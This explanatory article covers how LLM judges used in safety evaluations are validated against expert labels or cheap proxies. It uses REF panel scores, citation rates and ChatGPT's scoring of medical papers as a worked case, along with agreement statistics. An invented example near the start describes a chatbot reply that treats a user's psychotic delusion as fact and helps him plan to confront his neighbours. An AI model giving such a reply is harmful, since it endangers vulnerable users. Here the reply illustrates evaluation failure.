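# Checking an LLM judge against experts or against a proxy: REF scores and citations in medicine, and what they imply for judging safety evaluations

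## What does it mean to validate an LLM judge, and against what?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that reads a piece of text and gives it a score or a label. Researchers use judges mostly to score the output of other language models. In a safety evaluation, for example, a team sends a model hundreds or thousands of test messages and may use a judge to estimate what share of the replies were harmful. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this practice as increasingly common and its reliability as mixed. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rates a judge produces are used in decisions about whether to release a model.

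### One reply, three verdicts

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has not slept for four days, that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radiator, and that he is going round tonight to make them stop. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, advises him to write the messages down so that he can confront the neighbours with them, and gives him the number of a crisis line. The exchange is invented, but the reply is a typical safety-evaluation output, meaning something a model produced in a safety test that now needs a score.

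A keyword rule that passes any reply containing "crisis line" passes this reply. A clinician fails it because it treats a delusion as fact and helps prepare the confrontation, and a phone number at the end does not undo that. An LLM judge given a page of instructions about safe replies labels it safe, citing the warm tone and the referral. The judge's label is therefore correct if it is checked against the keyword rule, but wrong if it is checked against the clinician.

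Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They turned published case descriptions of people with psychosis into sixteen first-person messages and sent these to four chatbots. Two people and three LLM judges then scored the 64 replies on seven yes/no questions developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, including whether the reply validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. The radiator reply does badly on the first of these and well on the second, which is roughly why a clinician and a keyword rule would score it differently.

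### Target, proxy and validation

The target in this example is the clinician's verdict, which a qualified person gives by following stated criteria and which the LLM judge is meant to reproduce. The keyword rule is a proxy, a cheaper measure that people use in place of the target because they expect the two to correlate. They often do, since many bad replies to people in crisis contain no referral, and the rule would catch those.

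Validation means gathering evidence that a judge's scores mean what people use them to mean. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of recommended practices for using judges, takes its definition from measurement theory in the social sciences, where a measurement is valid when one can meaningfully interpret its scores as being about the concept. The underlying scheme, from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, goes from a loose idea ("a safe reply") to a worked-out version of it (the seven questions), then to an indicator (the judge) and finally to the scores. Each step can fail separately. For example, the seven questions might leave out something that matters to patients, or a judge might misapply sound questions.

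Validating an LLM judge means checking whether it is consistent with itself, whether it agrees with some label, and whether that label represents what we care about. These three questions are easy to confuse.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes checking whether a judge is consistent with itself before comparing it with people. To pass the first check, a judge should give similar scores when the wording of its instructions changes, and more than 70% of the variation in its scores should reflect real differences in quality rather than error. This order makes sense because inconsistency limits how often a judge can agree with an expert. If a judge calls the same reply safe on seven runs out of ten and harmful on the other three, we can expect a single run to match a clinician's verdict on that reply at most 70% of the time.

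Testing a judge for consistency needs no human labels, but a judge can pass and still be useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading. The study tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

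*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the same distinction in terms of error. Random error makes repeated runs differ, which reduces reliability, while systematic error pushes every run in the same direction, which reduces validity. Running the judge fifty times on the radiator reply and taking the majority verdict would remove most of the random error. But if a helpline number always makes the judge more likely to answer "safe", the majority verdict will still be wrong.

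Validation studies usually report a judge's agreement with a label. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported a rate of agreement between judges and experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These figures are respectable, but they depend on what counts as the right answer. In one study the review covers, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

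A judge's agreement with a label, however high, can't show whether the label measures what matters. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only the surface form of two answers, such as their length, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. A judge could therefore match those votes fairly often for reasons that have little to do with quality. A clinician's verdict is also an imperfect label, because clinicians predict harm rather than observe it and sometimes disagree with each other.

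### Measuring agreement

For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation coefficient, *r*. Write *x* for the clinician's scores, *y* for the judge's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means that the judge gives high scores to the replies that the clinician scores highly. A value near 0 means that the two sets of scores have little linear relationship, and a negative value means that the judge tends to give low scores to the replies that the clinician scores highly.

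Suppose the clinician rates five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for safety, and the judge rates them 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Their correlation is *r* = 6/√(10 × 4), or about 0.95, but they give the same score to only one reply. The judge gets the order nearly right but scores the replies one point too high on average. That may be harmless for ranking chatbots, but if a rule blocks every reply scoring under 3, the judge would let through both replies that the clinician would block.

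Many safety labels are a plain yes or no. Suppose a clinician and a judge each label 100 replies, with these results:

| | Clinician: harmful | Clinician: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 12 | 8 |
| Judge: safe | 8 | 72 |

Percentage agreement is the share of replies on which the two labels match: 12 + 72, or 84%. Some of that would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for it with a formula that *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sets out in its own two-step check of judges, correlation first and kappa second:

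κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if both parties assigned labels at random, each at their usual rate. The clinician and the judge each call 20% of replies harmful, so *P*ₑ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and κ = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention, which Reese and colleagues follow, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

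In the psychosis test, the two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels, which the three LLM judges matched at kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. The best judge's result is encouraging, but 0.75 and 0.80 are not quite comparable, because the raters' agreement was measured before they conferred and the judge's was measured against the labels they settled on afterwards.

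Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of mistake separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of truly acceptable outputs that it passes, here 72 of 80, or 90%. "Truly" means according to the target, here the expert labels, so both figures are only as reliable as those labels.

### The judge that always says "safe"

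All these measures are needed because harmful outputs are usually rare, and a high agreement rate can reflect only that rarity. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs are harmful and a judge labels every output "safe". It agrees with the experts on 95% of the outputs and its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is zero. Its kappa is also zero, because the agreement expected by chance is 95% too. Its correlation with the experts' labels is undefined, because a constant score makes the denominator zero.

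In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had an LLM judge label 54 model outputs for safety risk and compared the labels with his own. They matched 72.2% of the time, but always choosing the most common label would have matched 79.6%. The judge matched none of his labels on the 11 outputs he had marked as carrying some risk. The pilot was tiny and Reynolds alone supplied the reference labels, so it is weak evidence about judges in general. It does show that overall agreement can look passable even when the judge fails on the outputs a safety test is meant to find.

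The opposite failure is just as real. Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, gave 20 judges a set of conversations between users and the companion chatbot Replika. One of the judges, Mistral-medium-3, flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations, a specificity of about 10%. Whenever it did pass a conversation, the pass was correct. (One annotator set the reference labels, and revised them with the models' answers in view, so the exact figures deserve some caution. A gap this wide would probably survive a second opinion.)

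Kappa only partly corrects for the rarity of harmful outputs. The judge in the table has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. If 5% of outputs are harmful instead of 20%, the same judge's percentage agreement rises from 84% to 88.5%, while its kappa falls from 0.50 to about 0.29. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to chance-corrected measures because kappa can look poor when nearly every label is the same, even though the labels mostly match.

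Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, to kappa for choosing judges. Their example has 1,000 outputs, 83 of them violations. One judge agrees with the reference labels 90% of the time and misses 36 violations; another agrees 85% of the time and misses 20. The second judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, despite its lower percentage agreement.

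They also show that the difference a judge measures between two models' rates of harm is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the judge in the table that factor is 0.5, so a true gap of ten percentage points would show up as five. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models and that the reference labels are correct. The factor also gives equal weight to the rates of missed harms and false alarms, which will not suit every team. A team that sends every flagged output to a human reviewer may have good reason to care more about misses.

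### Why proxies tempt

All of these calculations need labels. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), describes experts as the best available standard for scoring model outputs, but also as slow, costly and sometimes mistaken. One of its test sets has only 48 questions on specialised biology, and it took three biologists with doctorates to score the answers. The keyword rule uses string matching, which costs almost nothing but fails when the phrasing changes.

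An LLM judge is also cheap. In a small pilot, the report's best judge was about as accurate as people with no special expertise, or more so, and by the report's rough estimate it cost less than a thousandth as much in time and money. That makes validation the expensive part, and so the obvious place to cut costs. Dev and colleagues still urge anyone building a test to validate the judge against domain experts before relying on it.

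Sometimes the obstacle to using expert scores is access rather than money. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research, expert panels grade each piece of work from 1* to 4* for originality, significance and rigour. But the scores for individual outputs "have been destroyed", according to REF 2021's *FAQs*, because they were personal data that was no longer needed. Citations are the natural proxy, especially in clinical medicine, where an earlier official analysis described in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) found that they were most strongly linked to REF scores.

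In *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025) checked ChatGPT's scores against both expert judgement and citations. Across the 100 journals with the most articles in the clinical medicine submissions, ChatGPT's average scores correlated at 0.495 with a measure built from departments' average REF scores, and at −0.148 with citation rates. Anyone who had only the citation rates would have concluded that ChatGPT was a poor judge. How much, then, can we learn from a proxy about a judge that should reproduce expert judgement? If we can't learn enough when the judge scores outputs from safety evaluations, how many expert labels do we need to validate it?

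## How closely do citations follow REF panel scores in medicine?

In medicine, papers with more citations tend to get higher REF scores, and the link is stronger than in most other fields. This makes ChatGPT's mixed results more surprising than they would be if experts and citations favoured different papers, since no judge could then agree well with both. The link is still weak enough that citations can mislead about a single paper, and perhaps about whole kinds of research.

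### How the panels reached a score

The 2021 exercise covered 185,594 outputs, mostly journal articles, from 157 institutions. More than 1,000 experts scored them in 34 subpanels, each responsible for one field, such as Clinical Medicine or Law. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* describes the steps:

1. The chair of the subpanel sends each output to two experts, who score it independently.
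2. The two experts confer and agree on a score on a nine-point scale.
3. The whole subpanel discusses the scores, and related subpanels meet to compare their standards. The organisers also check the spread of scores across all fields.
4. At some point in this process the nine points become the published four, from 1* ("recognised nationally") to 4* ("world-leading"). Ineligible or very weak work gets a zero.

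Two experts read every output, so each expert had about 370 to score. That is roughly one a day for a year, on top of an academic job, and according to the study it probably didn't leave time for a detailed assessment of each. But nearly all the articles had already passed a journal's review.

The experts in Clinical Medicine used the same criteria as those in the other health and life sciences. These include "scientific rigour and excellence", "the scale, challenge and logistical difficulty posed by the research" and "applicability and significance to the relevant service users". Experts look for some of these qualities, not all of them, and the list gives no weights. A large trial that changes how doctors treat patients or a laboratory finding that changes how biologists think about a disease could therefore earn 4*.

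The scores are not fully independent of citations. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven subpanels that could consult citation data, including Clinical Medicine. It describes these data as having a minor role, such as breaking a tie when two experts disagreed. Under the rules, every subpanel had to ignore journal impact factors, which are average citation counts for whole journals. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) adds that citation counts may sway reviewers even where they have no official role.

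So citations may have slightly influenced the REF scores, which would make the two agree more closely. This probably doesn't explain most of the agreement. Thelwall and colleagues trained software to predict REF scores, largely from bibliographic data. Its predictions were weak for psychology, where experts could consult citations, and reasonably accurate for mathematics, where they could not. Two fields are weak evidence, but we would expect the opposite if the experts were mainly copying citation counts.

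### From citation counts to a citation rate

Raw citation counts are hard to compare. An article from 2014 has had longer to collect citations than one from 2018, and researchers in some fields cite far more papers than researchers in others. A handful of papers also collect so many citations that they would dominate any average. The normalised citation rate is meant to deal with these problems. For a paper with *c* citations:

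normalised citation rate = ln(1 + *c*) / mean of ln(1 + *c*) for all articles in the same field and year

The natural logarithm, ln, compresses large counts. Adding 1 allows the formula to include papers with no citations, because ln(0) is undefined. Dividing by the mean puts all fields and years on the same scale, where 1 is average.

Suppose a paper has 20 citations and the mean of ln(1 + *c*) for its field and year is 2.0. The paper's rate is ln(21)/2.0 ≈ 3.04/2.0, or about 1.52. With 200 citations its rate would be about 2.65, so ten times the citations would less than double the rate. A paper in this field and year would need between six and seven citations to have a rate of exactly 1.

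(The formula printed in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* omits the division by *n*, the number of articles in the field, and so divides by the sum instead of the mean. In a field of 1,000 articles, the paper with 20 citations would then score about 0.0015. The description in words in the same study uses the mean, which is the only version in which 1 is average.)

Correcting citation counts for field often makes them follow REF scores less closely. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?*, compared REF scores with raw and normalised citations, one publication year at a time. Raw counts followed the experts' scores more closely in more than two thirds of fields, including Clinical Medicine. The researchers suspect the cause is how Scopus, the database behind the rates, assigns articles to fields. It does so mostly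 by journal, so a paper can be compared with papers from a different field. The same study tested other easily collected measures, such as tweets and the number of people who save a paper in the reference manager Mendeley. Citations followed REF scores more closely than Mendeley readers did in all but two fields, neither of them medical, so citations are a sensible choice of proxy in medicine.

### Agreement on single papers

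The strongest figure for medicine comes from the previous REF, in 2014. Statisticians at the Higher Education Funding Council for England compared experts' scores with citations for about 25,000 articles published in 2008. They used the Spearman correlation, which measures only how similarly scores and citations rank the articles. The correlation was 0.7 in Clinical Medicine, the highest of any field. Chemistry, physics and biology reached 0.6, while most of the social sciences, arts and humanities were below 0.3.

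The 0.7 may be somewhat too high, because the statisticians counted a paper once for each university that submitted it. Papers that several universities submit have more authors and tend to be both better and more cited.

A larger test became possible in March 2022, when the funding bodies gave a team at the University of Wolverhampton provisional scores for nearly all the journal articles in the 2021 exercise. The team had to delete the scores within weeks, so nobody can repeat the work. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* reports the main comparison, of 87,739 articles from 2014 to 2018, with duplicates within each field removed. Citation rates correlated positively with REF scores in all 34 fields, with correlations from 0.02 to 0.57. Medicine was among the highest, along with physics, chemistry and biology, under each of three ways of sorting papers into fields.

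The highest correlation in 2021 was 0.57, for chemistry, so Clinical Medicine's can't have been higher than that, which is clearly below the 0.7 from the earlier exercise. Leaving out the duplicates may explain part of the drop. The shorter time that newer papers had to collect citations probably doesn't explain it, because the correlations barely changed when the team kept only the older articles.

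A positive correlation can hide a reversal at one end of the scale. Experts might prefer well-cited papers to uncited ones, for example, but score the most cited papers lower. To check for this, the team grouped articles with similar citation rates and plotted each group's average REF score. Wherever the correlation was above 0.1, the points lay close to a rising line or a gentle curve. In public health and physics, the most cited groups averaged close to 4. The team concludes that in fields like these, an excellent paper with few citations would be possible but surprising.

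The Wolverhampton team also tried to predict the scores. In *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) tested 32 algorithms on 84,966 articles, using half of each field's articles to predict the scores of the rest. Many of the inputs were citation rates: the paper's own, its authors' past rates and its journal's. Others included the number of authors and countries, the paper's length, and hundreds of words and phrases from titles and abstracts. Thelwall's *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models* reports that the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.028 in Art and Design to 0.562 in Clinical Medicine.

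Medicine was thus the field in which this mixture of data worked best. The result is weaker evidence about citations because the software also had other information to use. In Clinical Medicine, the phrases "randomly assigned" and "the primary outcome" were associated with higher REF scores, as was the word "funding", which journals in the *Lancet* family print in their abstracts. The software may have learned to recognise clinical trials and prestigious journals as well as much-cited papers.

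A journal's average citation rate is a poorer guide to a paper's REF score than the paper's own citation rate. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?*, correlated journal citation rates with the REF scores of 96,031 articles. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.43 across 27 broad fields and tended to be highest in the health and life sciences. Among the narrower fields, infectious diseases had the highest correlation, at 0.54. Journals that attract more citations publish better medical papers on average, but each also publishes papers that the experts rated lower.

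Without the article scores, later studies have had to give every article its department's mean score. *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) found that citation rates correlated with these means at only 0.223 across all fields. Even a perfect measure of article quality would correlate poorly with them, because a department's strongest and weakest papers get the same score. The drop therefore doesn't show that citations have become a worse guide.

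In medicine, panel scores and citations are not negatively correlated. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) treats this as established and looks for another explanation of ChatGPT's odd scores in Clinical Medicine.

### Where citations and experts part

The square of the 0.57 correlation is about 0.32, so the order of papers by citations accounts for only about a third of the variation in their order by REF score. Even the higher correlation of 0.7 from the earlier exercise accounts for only about half.

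No citation rate guarantees a 4*. The Wolverhampton team looked at the 25 most cited papers in each of the 34 fields and found no field where all 25 had received 4*, although seven came close. Traag and Waltman's counts for the 2014 exercise allow a similar check on Clinical Medicine alone. Universities submitted 5,385 papers there that were among the 10% most cited in the world for their field and year, but the panel gave 4* to only 3,107 outputs. So even if every 4* output was one of these highly cited papers, at least 2,278 of them, or 42%, scored lower.

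Papers are sometimes cited because they are wrong, as with the discredited article that linked the MMR vaccine to autism. A more common problem is that citations measure something narrower than the panels do. Thelwall notes that they mainly reflect a paper's influence on other scholars, and much less its rigour, originality or benefit to society.

Suppose a careful trial finds that a common knee operation works no better than physiotherapy. Surgeons read it and stop performing the operation, and thousands of patients avoid a pointless procedure. Most of those surgeons will never write a paper, so the change in their practice adds few citations. An expert applying the panel's criteria can credit the trial for its rigour and its value to patients.

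Research of this kind may be at a disadvantage generally. The main evidence is *Citation analysis may severely underestimate the impact of clinical research* (van Eck, Waltman and colleagues, 2012), which covers 32 medical fields and discusses cardiology, clinical neurology and surgery in detail. For each field, the researchers collected all the articles and reviews from 2006 to 2010, which came to between 75,000 and 141,000 papers in each of those three. Software selected the 2,000 most characteristic terms from the titles and abstracts and mapped them, placing terms that often appear together close to each other. The researchers coloured each term by the average citation score of the papers that used it.

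On the maps, terms from surgery and other treatments mostly appeared on one side, and terms from basic and diagnostic research on the other. Citations were generally below average on the treatment side and above average on the basic and diagnostic side. This split was clearest in clinical neurology. In cardiology, the divide between high and low citations only partly matched the divide between basic and clinical work. Some research areas received two or even three times as many citations per paper as others in the same field.

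Normalisation can't remove a gap like this, because it compares a paper with its whole field. Suppose a typical paper on brain surgery gets 4 citations and a typical laboratory study of neurons gets 12, and both belong to a field and year in which the mean of ln(1 + citations) is 2.0. Dividing each paper's ln(1 + citations) by that mean gives normalised citation rates of about 0.80 and 1.28. The surgery paper looks below average and the neuron study above average, though each is typical of its specialty.

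Earlier studies disagreed about the gap. One found that clinical papers in cardiology attracted more citations than basic ones. Van Eck and colleagues repeated its analysis and got the same result, but concluded that the few journals it used were not typical of the field. *The citation disadvantage of clinical research* (2019) later supported them, also finding that clinical papers tend to receive fewer citations than basic papers and are less likely to become hits.

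Van Eck and colleagues measured citations but had no expert scores to compare them with, so saying that citations underestimate clinical research means assuming that it is about as good, on average, as basic research in the same field. They attribute the citation gap to different citation habits, which is plausible, but their data can't rule out a difference in quality. Comparing REF scores for clinical and basic papers with equal citation rates would have been a good test, but this is no longer possible for the 2021 exercise. Trial vocabulary went with higher scores in Clinical Medicine, which suggests that the panel valued at least some clinical work highly. This doesn't settle whether citations underestimate clinical research, because large drug trials may collect many citations while surgical studies do not.

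### Why agreement looks stronger for institutions

Studies of whole institutions often report much closer agreement than studies of single papers. Traag and Waltman used results from the 2014 REF to try to explain the difference. For each institution and field, they compared the share of outputs rated 4* with the share of papers among the 10% most cited. In Clinical Medicine, the Pearson correlation was 0.86.

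Part of the explanation is that if citations rate some papers too high and others too low at random, the errors mostly cancel out in an average. The typical random error in an average of *n* papers is √*n* times smaller than the error for one paper. Institutions submitted an average of 432 outputs each to Clinical Medicine, which would make the random error about 21 times smaller.

Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. If citations undervalue surgery, a university with many surgeons will score too low however many papers it submits. The correlation across institutions can still be high if most of them have a similar mix of specialties.

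Institution size can raise the correlation further. When Traag and Waltman compared total numbers of 4* outputs and highly cited papers instead of shares, the correlation in Clinical Medicine rose from 0.86 to 0.98. A large medical school has more of both simply because it publishes more, so the 0.86 is more informative. To show how strong the effect of size can be, they multiplied two unrelated, invented measures by the same made-up institution sizes, and the resulting totals correlated at up to 0.7 or 0.8. In the real data for mathematics, the correlation was 0.39 for shares and 0.96 for totals.

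Traag and Waltman also measured the gaps between citation-based predictions and panel results, since a correlation gives little idea of their size. They used each institution's share of highly cited papers to predict its share of 4* outputs. In Clinical Medicine, the median difference from the panel's result was 2.9 percentage points, which is small for a league table. But the median difference was 14.7% when measured as a proportion of an institution's 4* outputs, which largely determine its funding. According to their simulations, this is clearly more than one would expect if a second panel had repeated the exercise.

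Thelwall and colleagues at Wolverhampton saw a similar pattern with their software. In the fields where it predicted best, including Clinical Medicine, institutions' predicted and actual average scores correlated at between 0.66 and 0.91. But replacing the experts' scores with predictions would have changed some smaller institutions' results by up to 25%. The team advised against using the predictions to help decide scores.

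The correlation for institutions also seems to depend heavily on which papers it includes. An earlier analysis by the publisher Elsevier found a correlation of only about 0.3 for Clinical Medicine. Traag and Waltman think the most likely reason is that Elsevier counted everything an institution had published, while they counted only the papers it had submitted. They did not test this, and the gap between 0.86 and 0.3 is large enough to make either figure hard to rely on alone.

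Traag and Waltman conclude that, based on agreement alone, citations could be an alternative to expert review of institutions in Clinical Medicine. They do not recommend the switch, mainly because universities might then pursue citations instead of good research. They accept that citations should generally not replace expert review of a single paper, because the errors that cancel out across 432 papers do not cancel out for one.

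## What happened when ChatGPT's scores for medical papers met both yardsticks?

The panel's scores for single papers no longer exist, so most of the studies below use the departmental mean score as their expert yardstick. "Department" here means everything one university submitted to one subpanel, which may not match a real department. This mean is itself a proxy, and a weak one in Clinical Medicine.

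### How weak is the expert yardstick?

If 90% of a department's papers earned 4* and 10% earned 3*, each paper counts as 3.9, so even a judge that matched the panel on every paper would not match the departmental mean.

The highest correlation such a perfect judge could reach follows from how widely the scores are spread. Within a department, the gaps between the papers' scores and their mean cancel out, so the covariance between paper scores and departmental means equals the variance of the means. The correlation then simplifies to:

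*r* = standard deviation of the departmental means / standard deviation of the paper scores

Thelwall and colleagues put this ceiling at 0.226 for Clinical Medicine. Its square is about 0.05, so differences between departments account for about 5% of the variation in the panel's scores. The other 95% is variation among papers from the same department, about which the proxy provides no information.

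The ceiling applies only to a judge that scores papers on their merits. A model that recognised each paper's department and gave the paper that department's mean score would correlate with the proxy at 1, but could not tell the department's good papers from its bad ones. A correlation close to the ceiling could therefore mean either that the model judges papers well or that it recognises their departments.

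### One negative field out of 34

The first large test was Thelwall and Yaghi's (2024) *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* It sampled up to 200 articles from each of the 34 REF fields, half from the departments with the highest mean scores and half from those with the lowest. Sampling only the extremes makes the departmental mean a better guide to individual papers, which raises the ceiling well above what it would be if all departments were included.

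The judge was ChatGPT 4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of ChatGPT 4o. Its instructions were the REF's guidelines for panel members, lightly reworded. It received only each article's title and abstract, and wrote a short report containing a score from 1* to 4*. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each article and averaged the scores. They left out the full texts partly because earlier small tests had given better results without them, and partly because they didn't have all of them.

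In 33 fields, ChatGPT's scores correlated positively with the departmental means, with correlations ranging from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. In Clinical Medicine the correlation was −0.12. With 200 articles, a correlation that small is hard to tell from zero, but it stood out because related fields had much higher correlations.

Thelwall and Yaghi suspected an experimental error, so they drew the sample again and got almost the same result. This check could not have revealed the actual problem, because the new sample came from the same extreme departments.

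The researchers also considered three features of medical abstracts that might mislead ChatGPT. Authors whose findings may change how doctors treat patients tend to word their conclusions cautiously, and their abstracts are full of sample sizes and other statistics. Many abstracts also have headings such as "Methods" and "Conclusions", which the researchers had removed. Putting the headings back moved the correlation only to −0.035, so they thought the first two explanations were more likely.

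The best result, in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, also deserves some suspicion, because ChatGPT may score laboratory science above social science. The top department was at Imperial College London, and its papers were mostly neuroscience, such as a study of nerve regrowth in rodents with spinal injuries. Papers from the lowest-scoring departments included one on psychotherapists working remotely during the pandemic. In this sample, scoring laboratory science higher would look much like recognising quality.

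A separate study made the result for medicine harder to interpret. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* had ChatGPT score each of 117,650 articles once. The articles came from 26 fields of the Scopus database and were published between 2003 and 2023. The comparison with citations left out the 2023 articles because they had had too little time to collect any significant number. ChatGPT's scores correlated positively with citation counts in every field, including Medicine. The correlations were modest, averaging between 0.23 and 0.25 across fields, depending on the year.

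In 2024, ChatGPT's scores in medicine seemed to agree with citations and to disagree slightly with experts' scores. But the two samples were very different. The REF articles were papers that UK universities had chosen as their best, while the Scopus articles came from journals of all kinds, with equal numbers from each journal within a field. In Medicine, the journals with the lowest ChatGPT scores included many from countries where English is not the main language, some with translated abstracts. These journals also tended to get fewer citations. A group of journals with low values on both measures can produce a positive correlation even if the two measures don't agree about the leading journals.

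### Every article in Clinical Medicine

Thelwall and colleagues then had ChatGPT 4o-mini score all 9,872 Clinical Medicine articles that they could match to a Scopus abstract, five times each. Its average scores correlated with the departmental means at 0.134, with a 95% confidence interval (a range reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.114 to 0.153. The correlation was 0.153 for the full-size ChatGPT 4o and 0.123 for the older ChatGPT 3.5 turbo. All three confidence intervals exclude zero, so the earlier negative result does not hold for the field as a whole.

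Averaging five runs raised the correlation by 22% for 4o-mini, 29% for 4o and 47% for 3.5 turbo, compared with single runs. A single run usually gives a whole number of stars, so a strong 3* paper and a weak 3* paper often get the same score. Over several runs, the stronger paper will occasionally get 4*, which raises its average above the weaker paper's.

A correlation of 0.134 looks poor until one compares it with the ceiling of 0.226. If a paper's department affects ChatGPT's score only through the paper's quality, then:

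*r*(ChatGPT, departmental mean) = *r*(ChatGPT, paper's REF score) × 0.226

Dividing by 0.226 gives an underlying correlation of about 0.59 for 4o-mini and 0.68 for 4o. If accurate, these figures are impressive, since both exceed the 0.562 that the Wolverhampton team's software achieved after training on real REF scores. Thelwall and colleagues say more cautiously that the underlying correlation "may be moderate rather than weak". Their caution is sensible because the calculation assumes that ChatGPT has no bias for or against particular departments' topics or styles, and the results for two of the 31 departments suggest that it does.

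When the researchers averaged ChatGPT's scores within each department, the correlation with the departments' mean REF scores rose to 0.395, though the confidence interval was wide (0.047 to 0.657) because there were so few departments. Leicester had the highest REF mean but the sixth-lowest ChatGPT average, while Warwick had the second-lowest REF mean and the second-highest ChatGPT average.

These two departments explain the negative result of 2024. Leicester's 81 articles would nearly fill a top group of 100, and Warwick's 78 would make up much of the bottom group. By chance, the original sample drew heavily on the two departments that least fit the general pattern. The design was meant to make the proxy more informative, but it made the result depend on a few universities' publishing habits.

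Leicester's most frequent journals were the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), with 13 articles, and *The Lancet*, with 10. Both mainly publish research on patients. Warwick's most frequent journal was *eLife*, a general journal of biology and biomedicine, with 11 articles.

### The journal comparison

Thelwall and colleagues then compared whole journals. For each journal, they calculated the average ChatGPT score, the average departmental mean and the average normalised citation rate of its articles in the sample. The 9,872 articles came from 767 journals. Since there was no natural cutoff, they repeated the analysis for the 50, 100, 200 and 500 journals with the most articles, and then for all of them. The table gives the correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

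| Journals | ChatGPT and REF | ChatGPT and citations | REF and citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.517 (0.279 to 0.695) | −0.245 (−0.490 to 0.036) | 0.245 (−0.036 to 0.490) |
| 100 | 0.495 (0.331 to 0.630) | −0.148 (−0.335 to 0.050) | 0.288 (0.097 to 0.458) |
| 200 | 0.378 (0.253 to 0.491) | −0.035 (−0.173 to 0.104) | 0.305 (0.174 to 0.426) |
| 500 | 0.232 (0.147 to 0.313) | 0.022 (−0.066 to 0.109) | 0.257 (0.173 to 0.337) |
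| 767 | 0.152 (0.082 to 0.220) | 0.037 (−0.034 to 0.108) | 0.149 (0.079 to 0.217) |

For the 100 largest journals, ChatGPT's scores agreed fairly well with the REF measure, and the REF measure agreed somewhat with citations, but ChatGPT's scores did not agree with citations. Three correlations like these can coexist because none is close to 1. Among the leading journals, there is no sign of the expected positive relationship between ChatGPT's scores and citations. The interval for that correlation includes zero in every row, so the results don't establish a negative relationship in medicine either.

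As the cut-off drops to include smaller journals, ChatGPT's correlation with REF scores falls from 0.517 to 0.152, and its correlation with citations rises from −0.245 to about zero. This is partly because the average journal in the full set has about 13 articles, and many must have far fewer, so their averages are noisy. Journals that depart from the general pattern also have less influence among 767 journals than among 50.

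ChatGPT's advantage over citations also disappears when all the journals are included. Among the top 100 journals, its scores follow the REF measure much more closely than citations do (0.495 against 0.288), but across all 767 the two are almost equal (0.152 and 0.149). The 100-journal row is reasonable to quote because its averages are based on more articles, but it is also one of the most favourable to ChatGPT.

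The most striking exceptions among the 50 largest journals are the famous *NEJM*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*, which have high citation rates but tend to get low scores from ChatGPT. Many other journals get high ChatGPT scores relative to their citation rates.

### What earned a high score

To see what ChatGPT's scores went along with, the researchers divided the articles at the median score of 3.6 and looked for words that were much more common in one half than in the other. These are some of the clearest differences, as percentages of articles whose title or abstract contained the word:

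| Word | Higher-scoring articles | Lower-scoring articles |
|---|---|---|
| we | 92.7% | 69.3% |
| here | 45.2% | 17.6% |
| reveal | 15.7% | 3.9% |
| gene | 30.2% | 16.7% |
| patient | 27.6% | 47.4% |
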